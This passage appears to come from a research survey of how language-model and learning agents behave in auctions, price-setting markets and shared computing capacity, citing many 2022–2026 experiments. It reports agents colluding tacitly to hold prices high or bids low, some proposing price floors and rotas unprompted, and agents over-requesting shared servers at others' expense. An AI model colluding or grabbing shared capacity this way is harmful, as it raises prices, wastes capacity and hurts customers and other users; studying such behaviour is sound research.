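Bidding is harder when nobody knows what the item is worth. A company might bid for a month of GPU time to rent it out later, at a price that all the bidders have to guess. The bidder with the most optimistic guess is likely to win and pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Shah and colleagues found this in GPT-4 models. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports the same for ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents with high estimates, although feedback from earlier auctions reduced the problem. The equilibrium bid was not always the best reply to these agents, particularly when they bid aggressively, so a company that programmed its bidder to play the equilibrium strategy could earn less against them than it would with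 another strategy.

### Mistakes when the chance of winning is known

A bad bid may come from misjudging rivals or from choosing badly among known options. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, isolated the choice itself. They gave six small open models a value and a menu of five or seven bids, each with its estimated chance of winning. Under a pay-your-bid rule, the model had to find the bid with the highest

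expected profit = chance of winning × (value − bid)

If the value is 10 and bids of 4, 6 and 8 win 30%, 60% and 80% of the time, the expected profits are 1.80, 2.40 and 1.60. A bid of 6 is the best of the three, and bidding 8 instead lowers the expected profit by a third.

When winning chances were based on eBay closing prices, a simple calculator earned 98% of the best possible expected profit and random choice earned 71%. When the models had to answer after 768 tokens of reasoning, wrong answers cost them 7% to 17% of the calculator's profit. Arithmetic errors caused little of this loss for five of the six models. The models often wrote down figures that showed which bid was best and then picked another, and their wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu.

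Much of the loss disappeared when the models could reason for longer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the five models that Khaleti and colleagues tested closed at least 91% of the gap between their results without reasoning and the calculator's. For four of these models, a decision then cost between half a cent and just over one cent, so limiting an agent's reasoning would not be worth the saving on any sizeable GPU purchase.

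### Language models as buyers and sellers

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (September 2026), Struski, Swistak and colleagues ran double auctions between language models, copying an experiment with human traders that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with values and costs from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The competitive outcome is six trades at $2, but each agent knew only its own value or cost.

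Each market ran for five rounds, and each agent could trade once per round. Up to 300 times a round, the software picked a random agent, which could improve on the best bid or offer on its own side, or trade by accepting the best price on the other side. The researchers ran ten markets for each of three models: the March 2026 versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, price dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2, as a percentage of $2.

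| Traders | Trades, rounds 1 and 5 | Price dispersion, rounds 1 and 5 | Share of possible welfare, rounds 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 and 3.5 | 20.1% and 15.6% | 47% and 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 and 4.1 | 24.7% and 28.1% | 83% and 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 and 6.2 | 27.6% and 11.7% | 79% and 91% |
| Smith's human traders | 5 and 6 | 11.8% and 3.5% | not reported |

Human prices moved steadily towards $2, and only GPT-5.4 mini showed a similar trend. The larger GPT-5.4 did worst, with 36% of possible welfare in its fourth round, but Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to compare model sizes. They give no welfare figure for people, so the evidence that the language models did worse than people comes from prices and, for the two larger models, from the number of trades.

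Most of the agents' new bids and offers improved on the last one by one cent. At that rate it takes about 100 orders to close a $1 gap, and 22 agents had to share 300 turns. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the bid and the offer had almost met, while Gemini agents accepted a gap of about 50 cents on average. An agent that misses a profitable trade to gain a cent has misjudged the risk, although holding out for a better price can be sensible. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have produced more trades.

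Gode and Sunder's random traders came much closer to full efficiency, though under different market rules. Random pricing avoids this kind of stalemate because a trader will often accept a wide gap by chance.

In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), language-model traders achieved 88.6% of possible welfare in a call market, which collects bids and offers and then matches them all at once, compared with 71.5% in continuous double auctions and 56.4% when they bargained in pairs. A GPU exchange with many such agents might therefore do better to match orders at set times, which leaves less room for one-cent haggling.

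### Selling against rivals that adapt

In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models as sellers. In each round, an agent offered a product and a price to each of 24 customers, whose preferences it had to infer. The agent competed with three simple programs that raised their prices after a sale and lowered them after a loss. Partway through, half of the customers changed their preferences without notice.

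The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, earned 32% of the profit available to a seller that knew the customers' preferences and the rivals' offers. No real seller could reach that benchmark. Thompson sampling, a learning algorithm, is a fairer comparison because it had to learn from wins and losses. It earned $1,426, which was more than what six of the eleven models earned at their default settings. Claude Opus 4.6 earned about twice as much as Thompson sampling.

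Extra reasoning changed the kind of mistake models made. GPT-5.4 earned $266 without it and $1,936 at a high reasoning setting. At the high setting, it lost far fewer sales that it could have won at a profit, but the amount it gave up by charging too little rose from $3,054 to $5,058. An agent that bids to answer prompts faces a similar choice between losing work and charging too little for it.

Newer models did not reliably sell better. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 10% of the benchmark at its default setting, compared with 29.5% for Opus 4.6. Stronger models than these were available by December 2026, but results like this are a reason not to assume they bid better.

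### A simulated market for radio spectrum

Of the resources in these experiments, radio spectrum is the closest to GPU time, because a right to use a frequency for a fixed period also loses its value if nobody uses it. *BLAST* (Abognah and Basir, 2026) simulated three buyers and a seller with 25 blocks of spectrum. All four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and were compared with agents that followed fixed formulas, under three ways of selling. The buyers valued spectrum at $10, $15 and $20 per megahertz in one scenario, and all at $20 in the other.

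| Buyers' values | Sale method | Welfare with language models | Welfare with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Posted price | $2,775 (53.4%) | $2,800 (57.1%) |
| Different | First-price auction | $2,600 (48.1%) | $2,775 (56.6%) |
| Different | Second-price auction | $3,050 (64.9%) | $2,550 (55.4%) |
| Equal | Posted price | $4,050 (75.0%) | $3,975 (75.0%) |
| Equal | First-price auction | $3,525 (75.0%) | $3,975 (75.0%) |
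| Equal | Second-price auction | $4,050 (71.0%) | $4,275 (75.0%) |

The percentages are hard to compare because Abognah and Basir measured efficiency against a benchmark that changed from run to run. With equal values, for example, the same $4,050 counts as 75% under posted prices and 71% in the second-price auction. In dollars, the language-model agents did better in two of the six settings and worse in four. Their largest gain was 20%, in the second-price auction with different values.

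That gain must have come from decisions such as when to buy or what minimum price to set, not from the model discovering truthful bidding. Abognah and Basir had instructed the agents to bid close to their true values in second-price auctions, and the fixed-rule agents bid truthfully too.

The language-model agents were also much more active in most of the auctions. In the second-price auctions they made 54 transactions against 22 when values differed, and 103 against 25 when values were equal, counting attempts that ended without a sale. They completed only 25 and 23 of these, respectively, so most of the extra activity transferred no spectrum.

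Abognah and Basir attribute the lower welfare in the second-price auction with equal values to aggressive bidding that led to poor allocations. Unsold blocks are a more likely cause, because welfare is the same whichever of the three identical buyers wins. The paper gives one figure for each setting and no range across repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The buyers also valued each megahertz separately, so the simulation did not test how language models bid when a job needs many linked units at once.

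## Collusion among bidding agents

An agent that bids too low usually loses the auction, but if its rivals also bid low, it can keep winning its share and pay much less. In tacit collusion, buyers keep their bids low, or sellers keep their prices high, without an explicit agreement. Researchers have produced both patterns many times with learning algorithms and language models, but have seldom found agents punishing a rival that breaks the pattern. How far bids fall or prices rise depends heavily on the number of agents, their software and their instructions.

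### How repetition can keep bids low

Suppose two agents each value a GPU-hour at $3, and the seller holds a first-price auction every hour. If both bid 10 cents and the seller breaks ties by coin toss, each earns $1.45 an hour on average. If one agent bids 11 cents instead, it wins for certain and earns $2.89. In a single auction, this incentive to outbid drives both bids up to about $3.

When the auction repeats, the rival notices that it has lost and can respond by bidding close to $3 from then on. The agent that broke the pattern gains an extra $1.44 once and gives up $1.45 in every later hour. Whether this deters it depends on γ, the value it places today on a dollar of profit in the next auction. If the item is worth v and the low bids are close to zero, the pattern holds when

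v / (2(1 − γ)) ≥ v

The left side is the value of winning half of all auctions forever, and the right side is the value of winning once and earning nothing afterwards. The condition holds if γ is at least 1/2, as it would be for almost any owner in an hourly auction. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) shows that the threshold is practically the same in a second-price auction.

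Agents can also take turns winning, and to do so they need to know only who won the last auction. Second-price auctions look especially vulnerable to this. The agent whose turn it is can bid its full value without raising the price it pays, and a rival that wins out of turn would have to pay that amount. In theory, then, patient agents can collude under either rule, though theory does not predict that they will.

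Sellers face the same problem in reverse, because each can gain by undercutting the others. Explicit collusion is easier to recognise than tacit collusion. In the simulated auctions of *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, sellers with a chat channel proposed price floors and rotas to each other, although nobody had told them to coordinate. Agents without such a channel can communicate only through their bids and prices.

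Low bids can have causes other than collusion. Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, points out that a seller can lose the same income whether an agent has explored too little to find better bids, is stretching a limited budget, or punishes rivals for outbidding it. Only the agent that punishes rivals is enforcing low bids, and a seller that treats the other two as a cartel may choose the wrong remedy.

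### Simple learning algorithms in auctions

Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated two bidders that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a score for each possible bid, usually makes the bid with the highest score and occasionally tries another at random. After each auction, it updates the score of the bid it made:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + γ × highest current score)

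In the main simulations, the learning rate α was 0.05 and the discount factor γ was 0.99. Both bidders valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each auction format had 1,000 runs of a million auctions each. By the end, the seller's average income per auction was 0.24 under the first-price rule and 0.95, the highest bid allowed, under the second-price rule.

These algorithms kept no record of earlier auctions apart from their scores, so they could not have followed a plan to punish each other. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to how the scores change. Suppose both agents bid 0.30 until one tries 0.35 and starts winning every time. The other now earns nothing and experiments until it also bids 0.35. Each again wins half the auctions but pays more than before, so the score for 0.35 falls below the old score for 0.30, and both agents drift back to 0.30.

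Under the second-price rule, a winner's bid does not affect the price it pays, so the winner gains nothing by bidding less. Even when the researchers started second-price bidders at 0.40 each, the bids rose back to the competitive level.

Telling bidders what bid would have won removed most of the effect, because they could then update the score of every possible bid after each auction. Once the rival bids 0.35, for example, an agent learns that 0.30 would have lost, and its score for 0.30 falls sharply. First-price bids then settled near 0.90. Google began giving advertisers the same information when it switched its display-advertising auctions to first prices in 2019. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that this information could instead help agents coordinate if their owners switched to algorithms that remember recent bids.

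Kolumbus and Nisan's regret-minimising agents had the same information and also bid competitively in first-price auctions. The low prices in their second-price auctions depended on one agent having a lower value than its rival, whereas Banchio and Skrzypacz gave both agents the same value.

The advantage of second-price auctions also depends on the bidding software. Rawat varied many features of simulated auctions at once and found that, when Q-learning agents had constant values, the auction format made almost no difference to the seller's income, while changing the number of bidders altered it by about 11% of its average. Second-price auctions earned more when the agents were contextual bandits, learning algorithms that also use information about each auction. First-price auctions earned more when the agents were pacing programs, which spread a fixed budget over many auctions. A GPU buyer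 with a monthly budget may resemble a pacing program more than a Q-learner. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) likewise links the low income from first-price auctions to specific versions of Q-learning bidding against each other.

### Several items of different quality

Search engines sell several advertising positions at once, some of which attract more clicks than others, much as a cloud company might sell fast and slow GPUs together. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024) simulated such auctions in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*. The simulations had up to five bidders, who had different valuations and used algorithms that remembered earlier rounds.

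Bids tended to stay below the competitive benchmark under both payment rules tested. Under the first, which search engines commonly use, each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. The second used VCG payments, which make truthful bidding the best strategy in a single auction. The seller's income was about the same or lower under VCG.

Better-informed algorithms produced more efficient allocations but less income for the seller. Some of them could work out what other bids would have earned. Feedback let Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders do the same, but there it raised the seller's income. Feedback that restores competition between two equal bidders for one item may therefore not do so when the bidders and items differ. Income also fell when several advertisers bid through the same intermediary. GPU buyers that bid through the same broker could also reduce the seller's income, even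 if none of them intended to.

### Language models as bidders

The evidence on language models in repeated auctions is more limited. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* reports 24 runs of a first-price auction between two GPT-4 agents with the same value for the item. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and the agents kept written plans and notes from one round to the next.

Each run's prompt included one of two reminders, both true and neither mentioning cooperation. In half the runs, the reminder was that lower bids mean lower payments. Each agent's average profit per auction was 11.5% of the item's value, leaving the seller about 77%. In the other half, the reminder was that higher bids win more often. Each agent's average profit was 0.6%, and the seller received almost 99%.

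After each round, the winner was told what bid would have been enough to win, and the loser was told the winning bid. The same feedback made Q-learners compete, but some agents here still kept bidding well below value. A language model can interpret this feedback as a reason to bid more or as a sign that its rival is also bidding low. The data were collected in March 2024, and current language models may respond differently.

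### Language models as sellers

Most experiments with language models study sellers that set prices. In the standard version, each seller has a cost of $1 per unit, and customers move gradually towards cheaper sellers or buy nothing. With two sellers, the single-round equilibrium price is $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge $1.92. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* found prices above equilibrium with GPT-4 and again in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, whose average price was $1.79.

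*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such high prices survive changes to the market. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters, and their prompts specified how much weight to give future profit. Two patient agents settled at $1.80 after about 195 rounds, while two agents prompted to consider only the current round charged $1.47.

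Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above equilibrium with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. They used an equilibrium price of $1.47 in every case, but the equilibrium price falls as sellers join the market. The last two columns of the table use the equilibrium price for the actual number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Rise above $1.47 | Equilibrium for this number of sellers | Rise above that equilibrium |
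|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Adding a fourth and fifth seller still lowered prices a great deal, but prices stayed above the competitive level even with five. Five-seller prices never settled within 1,000 rounds, so the reported figure is the lowest price in the final round, which understates what customers paid.

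Differences between two agents weakened coordination in most cases. Prices were 10% above equilibrium when a patient agent faced an impatient one, 7% above when only one agent could see its rival's past prices, and 2% to 8% above when the rival used Q-learning. Pairing the model with a smaller 14-billion-parameter model barely changed the price, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one.

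Other models behaved differently. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged $2.31, and a patient agent with an impatient rival still charged 36% more than the equilibrium price. Since $2.31 is well above the monopoly price, which is what a well-run cartel would charge, these agents were giving up profit.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in each market and ran them on the cheapest models of four companies. Lee measured the share of the possible gain from collusion that sellers captured, where 0% is equilibrium profit and 100% is monopoly profit. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79%, four of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%, and four of a DeepSeek model 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured nothing, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

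Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and mixed markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini opened at the highest prices and earned less than Claude or DeepSeek when they shared a market, because Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and kept more of the customers.

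How an owner sets up an agent can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that chose a price every round and saw the full price history, including their rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. The set-ups differed in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing rivals' prices. Most conventional learning algorithms also reached competitive prices, but those that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds.

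### Is anyone punishing the cheaters?

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, directly tested whether sellers would retaliate against a rival that undercut them, which cannot be determined from price levels. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the other seller's response with its behaviour in the original. Even a seller that cares only about current profit would lower its price by 29% to 44% of the cut, so Tran and Yu looked for a larger response and for evidence that the cut lost money.

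Tran and Yu trained small language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned more in practice rounds. A model that practised against itself learned to add a fixed amount to its cost and ignored its rival. A model that practised against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high. When this second model was paired with a copy of itself, both charged twice their cost and earned 1.50 times the equilibrium profit. Although the model had learned to avoid price cuts that its rival would match, neither copy reacted to a 10% cut by the other, so undercutting would have been profitable.

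A model trained against a rival that often undercut it learned to match the cuts. Two copies of it earned 1.49 times the equilibrium profit, nearly the same as the pair that never retaliated, but they punished cheating to some extent. Copies enforced their high prices in four of the nine training runs. Even in those runs the enforcement was weak, because cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, although cuts of 20% lost money.

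Nine other language-model pricing agents were given instructions but no such training. Of these, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some of the other models also mentioned price wars but never retaliated.

These findings weaken one earlier argument that agents collude. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* found that agents' prices followed their rivals' earlier prices, as they would if agents were punishing price cuts. Tran and Yu reproduced that pattern with an agent told to care only about the current round. But they did not retest GPT-4, and the earlier paper has other evidence. When its researchers replaced an agent's written plans with plans to avoid a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. Such plans can keep prices up even if no rival would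 start a price war.

The same test did find that Q-learning sellers punished price cuts. They responded to a cut with another 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first lost money. So simple algorithms can learn to enforce high prices with enough training.

### Would this happen in a GPU market?

These results could mean that language models tend to collude in almost any market, or that high prices arise because researchers usually test a few patient copies of one model. The evidence partly supports both explanations. Prices above equilibrium have appeared with models from several companies, and with five sellers as well as two. But the markup shrinks when more sellers compete, ranges from zero to near-monopoly levels depending on the model, and rarely comes with enforcement.

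Collusion seems less likely in a GPU auction with dozens of independent buyers than in experiments with a few identical, patient agents. Buyers' jobs differ in value and urgency, and a buyer with a deadline tomorrow has little reason to lose today's auction for the sake of lower prices next month. Buyers also come and go, which makes it harder to learn how a particular rival will respond. The experiments mostly kept the same agents, with fixed values or costs, for hundreds of rounds.

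If many buyers ran the same model, some of this variety would disappear, but sharing a model would not be enough to make them collude. Lee's four single-model markets ranged from none of the collusive gain to 79% of it, so the choice of model matters. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested first-price bidding and found a slight correlation of 0.053 between the unexplained parts of bids from two deployments of one model, and practically none between different models. GPU buyers would also give their agents different prompts, budgets and jobs.

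The risk is greater in small parts of the market. Only a few companies may want a block of 512 linked GPUs in a particular month, and the same few may bid in every sale. If they all use a model that tends to hold back its bids, the conditions would be close to those of the experiments. Language models would also settle much sooner than simple algorithms. Keppo and colleagues' two patient agents settled after about 195 rounds, or eight days of hourly auctions, while a million auctions for the Q-learners would take 114 years at that rate. Monthly sales, however, would give even language models few chances to coordinate. Nobody has yet tested whether large groups of language-model buyers suppress their bids when their computing jobs change.

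### When collusion does more than move money

If every buyer lowers its bid in the same proportion, as in joint bid-lowering under proportional sharing, the buyers pay the seller less and welfare stays the same. Welfare was also unaffected in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions, because the two bidders valued the item equally.

Taking turns reduces welfare if the agents value the capacity differently, as when agent A alternated with B and C in the earlier two-GPU example. The loss grows with the gap in value, and it would be largest when an urgent job waits for a routine one.

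Collusion among sellers does more immediate damage because high prices turn customers away. In Lee's market, the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 1.7% at the equilibrium price to 23.7% at the monopoly price. By the same demand formula, the total gain from trade falls by about 14%. In a GPU market, the lost customers correspond to unused GPU hours.

Suppressed bids can have a similar effect over several years. Suppose a GPU costs its owner the equivalent of 0.40 per auction to buy and run. An income of 0.95 would cover this, but Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price average of 0.24 would not. The owner would be better off not replacing the GPU, even though buyers value it at more than 0.40. An income of 0.60 would still cover the cost, so low bids don't always discourage supply. None of these experiments let sellers decide how much capacity to build, so they do not measure the long-run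 loss.

### What a seller can change

Changing the payment rule is an unreliable defence against collusion, because the better rule depends on the bidders' software, which a GPU seller usually cannot observe and buyers can replace at any time.

The case for feedback depends on what the seller discloses. Telling each bidder only the bid it needed to win helps simple algorithms learn without identifying a rival to reward or punish. With just two bidders, the winner still learns its rival's exact bid, so this approach protects better against collusion in larger auctions. Publishing all bids and bidders' names gives agents much more information to coordinate with. Keppo and colleagues' results support limiting access to rivals' histories. When one agent lacked this data, the average price was just over 22 cents lower with both the DeepSeek model and GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5-mini's prices were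 still 42% above equilibrium.

Adding bidders is the most consistent way to reduce collusion. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions, a third Q-learning bidder made collusion harder, but collusion returned when the agents put even more weight on future profit. Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested an outsider that bid a random amount between 0 and 1. The two learning agents would have done best to bid 0.50 each, but they mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65. In Decarolis and colleagues' advertising auctions, adding a random bidder led to an efficient allocation in every run.

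A seller should not take this as a reason to place random bids of its own. Against bids of 0.60, a random bid between 0 and 1 wins 40% of the time, which leaves the GPU idle unless the seller has a job for it. Real outside customers, or honest bids for the seller's own jobs, add competition without that waste. A reserve price is simpler and guarantees a minimum income from each sale. With a reserve of 0.20, Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price bidders shifted towards higher bids, but these were still well below their values.

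Instructing agents not to collude can also reduce collusion. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, just above cost. But an agent's owner profits from collusion, so they have little reason to add such an instruction. A GPU seller also cannot easily check whether a buyer's private prompt contains it.

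## Crowding, over-requesting and capture of shared capacity

A bid costs money, so an agent has a reason to hold back when it has little need for the capacity. Many shared systems instead let agents send requests or join a queue for free, or for a fee unrelated to the delay they cause others. Agents may then request more in total than the system can supply, or all rush to one server and leave another idle. A few may also keep taking the cheap capacity until the rest cannot finish their jobs. Experiments with language models have produced all of these failures, though mostly in small groups and over a few rounds. Prompts that asked agents to consider the shared limit reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Giving each agent its own random number worked better, but only with some models.

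### Requesting more than the server can supply

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five language-model agents share one server. The agents produced images, text, video, code and speech, and more computing improved the quality of each agent's work. The server could supply 20 units per round (a unit being a trillion calculations a second), and each agent could request between 2 and 8. If the requests added up to a total R above 20, the server cut each agent's allocation to

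request × (20 / R)²

If all five agents request 4 units, each gets 4. If they all request 8, R is 40 and each gets only 2, so half the server's capacity goes to waste. The square in the formula causes this waste, because a server that scaled requests down in simple proportion would still give each agent 4 units.

The rule also rewards large requests. Suppose four agents request 4 units each. A fifth agent gets 4 units if it requests 4. If it requests 8, it gets 5.6 and the others drop to 2.8 each. Whatever the others request, an agent gets the most by requesting 8. Agents that care only about their own output will therefore all request 8 and end up with 2 each.

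Huang and colleagues tested three prompts, with three runs per prompt and five rounds per run. Every prompt told the agents to produce high-quality work and to avoid triggering the cuts. One prioritised the quality of the agent's own work, one prioritised avoiding cuts, and one set no priority. After each round, the agents learned how much the server had allocated and how much it had cut. They wasted more capacity under the prompt that prioritised quality than under the other two, but the cuts continued under all three. Some agents never lowered their requests and counted on the others to do so.

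Charging for each unit requested would reduce the incentive to over-request. When all five agents request 4 units, an agent that asks for slightly more gains 0.6 units for each extra unit it requests, and the other four together lose 1.6. If a unit is worth the same to every agent, a charge of between 60% and 100% of that value per unit requested would make it unprofitable for one agent to request more than 4 while the others request 4, and each agent would still want its 4 units. Huang and colleagues did not test such a charge.

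### Requesting too often

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, studied a simpler decision. In each round, three or four agents chose whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. The agents knew the capacity, the group size and the number of requests in recent rounds. An agent scored a point if it made a request and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

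The benchmark was a group of agents that each make requests at random with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. With four agents and room for two, each makes a request with probability 1/2, and demand exceeds capacity in 31% of rounds. Groups of smaller language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson caution that model size was not the only difference between these runs, so the comparison is weak evidence that more capable models do worse.

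The coin-flip benchmark is also demanding, because the scoring gives agents an incentive to request more than half the time. An agent that holds back when there is room loses a point. In equilibrium, four self-interested agents choosing at random each make requests 65% of the time, which overloads the system in 57% of rounds. The smaller models came close to that figure, and only the larger ones clearly exceeded it.

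Prompts had a large effect. With three agents and room for one, the random benchmark overloaded the system in 26% of rounds, agents with a cautious personality prompt in 25%, and agents with an optimistic one in 89%. The optimistic agents did not need to coordinate to reach 89%, since three agents that each make requests independently 80% of the time overload the system in 90% of rounds.

Similar behaviour makes overload worse in larger groups. If each agent makes a request with probability p, and the choices of any two agents have correlation ρ, then

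variance of total demand = N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 100 agents each make a request half the time, and there is capacity for 50 requests. If the agents choose independently, demand is typically about 5 requests above or below capacity. This gap grows to about 12 if the choices of any two agents have a correlation of only 0.05.

The welfare loss from overload depends on what the system does with excess requests, so the overload rate does not measure it directly. If four agents each flip a coin to decide whether to request one of two places, a server that still serves two agents when overloaded serves 1.6 per round on average. If it serves nobody when overloaded, the average drops to 1.

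### Rushing to the same server

Agents can also waste capacity when there is nearly enough for everyone. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 16 agents each had four rounds to finish one job. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. B could finish two jobs per round. A was down for the first two rounds and could then finish six per round. If a server received more requests than it could handle, it chose which to accept at random, and rejected agents could try again. The status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as down after A had recovered.

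The agents first had to discover that A was working. In a controlled test, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents never chose A in 1,152 decisions when the prompt contained only the basic rules or a reminder of them. After a 69-word description of how A could recover was added, some agents tried A, but the share depended on the layout of the status report. About 1% of agents tried A with a compact report, compared with 58% of the Luna agents and 99% of the Haiku agents with a longer report that gave each server its own timestamp.

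The recovery description also helped over whole runs. In one setting, Luna agents missed 61% of their deadlines with the basic rules, 52% with the reminder and 7% with the description.

Ezaki and colleagues then tested what happens after one agent finds the recovered server. They set up a final round with nine jobs left and room for six at A and two at B, so eight jobs could finish. The agents had the recovery description and a record showing that A had just served a request. All nine Haiku agents chose A in all 24 runs, so only six jobs finished each time and B was unused.

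Each agent had used correct information, yet any one of them would have done better at B. With the other eight at A, an agent had a 67% chance of finishing at A and a 100% chance at B. The agents could not see one another's current choices and did not know how many jobs were left. Even when Ezaki and colleagues told them that nine agents remained, every Haiku agent chose A.

Even so, the shared record cut missed deadlines in these tests from 29.7% to 18.8% with Haiku and from 34.1% to 14.1% with Luna. The benefit varied in a later comparison of five models, which counted the jobs finished in the final round. GPT-6.1 Sol finished 2.1 jobs without the record and 6 with it. Luna and Haiku barely changed because more of their agents chose A even without the record than in the earlier tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite finished 5.9 jobs without the record and 4.9 with it, a drop that was not statistically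 significant in the planned test. Its agents tended to choose B, the smaller server. All Claude Opus 5.5 agents chose A, except four that refused to answer.

Agents that cannot communicate could do better than this by choosing at random. If each of the nine independently chooses A with probability 0.74, they finish 7.4 jobs on average, which is the highest average possible when all nine use the same probability. None of the five models reached that average after seeing the record.

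Information about traffic can also keep agents moving in a crowd. In a version where both servers worked from the start, Luna agents that saw the previous round's request counts moved together. All 16 went to A, the ten that A rejected went to B, and the eight that B rejected went back to A. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

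Crowding does no harm if the remaining jobs can wait. With n jobs, h rounds left and capacities of a and b per round, sending every job to A loses

min(n, h × (a + b)) − min(n, h × a)

With nine jobs, the formula gives 8 − 6 = 2 for one round and 9 − 9 = 0 for two, and Haiku's results matched it in both cases. A training job that can start an hour later may therefore lose little from a rush, while a job due within the hour may lose everything.

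### Different numbers for identical agents

The nine agents received identical prompts, so each had the same probability of choosing A. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without explaining its purpose, to give the agents a basis for choosing differently. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs finished, out of a possible eight.

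| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The agents saw the same set of numbers in both arrangements, and the overall share of requests sent to A hardly changed. With Sol, 160 of 216 requests went to A when groups shared a number and 158 of 216 when they did not. But agents in groups that shared a number mostly made the same choice. In 17 of these 24 Sol groups, every agent chose A. In the other seven, most agents chose B, where only two jobs could finish.

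Sol appears to have applied a cut-off to the number. In an earlier test, it chose B in none of the 150 decisions where the number was below 0.7 and in 44 of the 66 where it was higher. Haiku ignored the number, and Luna almost entirely ignored it. Opus refused to answer in 72 of the 216 cases where its prompt contained a number. A seller therefore could not rely on unexplained numbers without knowing which models its customers use.

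Haiku's agents spread out when the prompt told them how to use their numbers. One rule sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and all others to A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. A looser rule still sent the low-numbered agents to B but let the others choose. It raised Haiku's average from 6 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the Luna agents that could choose also went to B. The first rule did no better than the looser one with Luna.

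Even if every agent follows a rule of this kind perfectly, the rule cannot guarantee eight finished jobs, because how many agents draw a low number varies. A scheduler that assigned seven jobs to A and two to B would finish eight every time.

### Why mixing models is not a reliable cure

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, concludes that model diversity and learning make overload worse when capacity is scarce. The experiment used seven agents built on very small language models from three families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. In each round, each agent either requested one unit or held back, and there was room for one to six requests. The scoring was the same as in Mori and Johnson's experiment.

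Each model predicted the next level of demand from a string of recent figures, and surrounding software turned that prediction into a probability of making a request. The models did not reason about the decision in words. Some agents tended to follow their model's prediction and others to do the opposite. In the versions with learning, these tendencies shifted with each agent's results.

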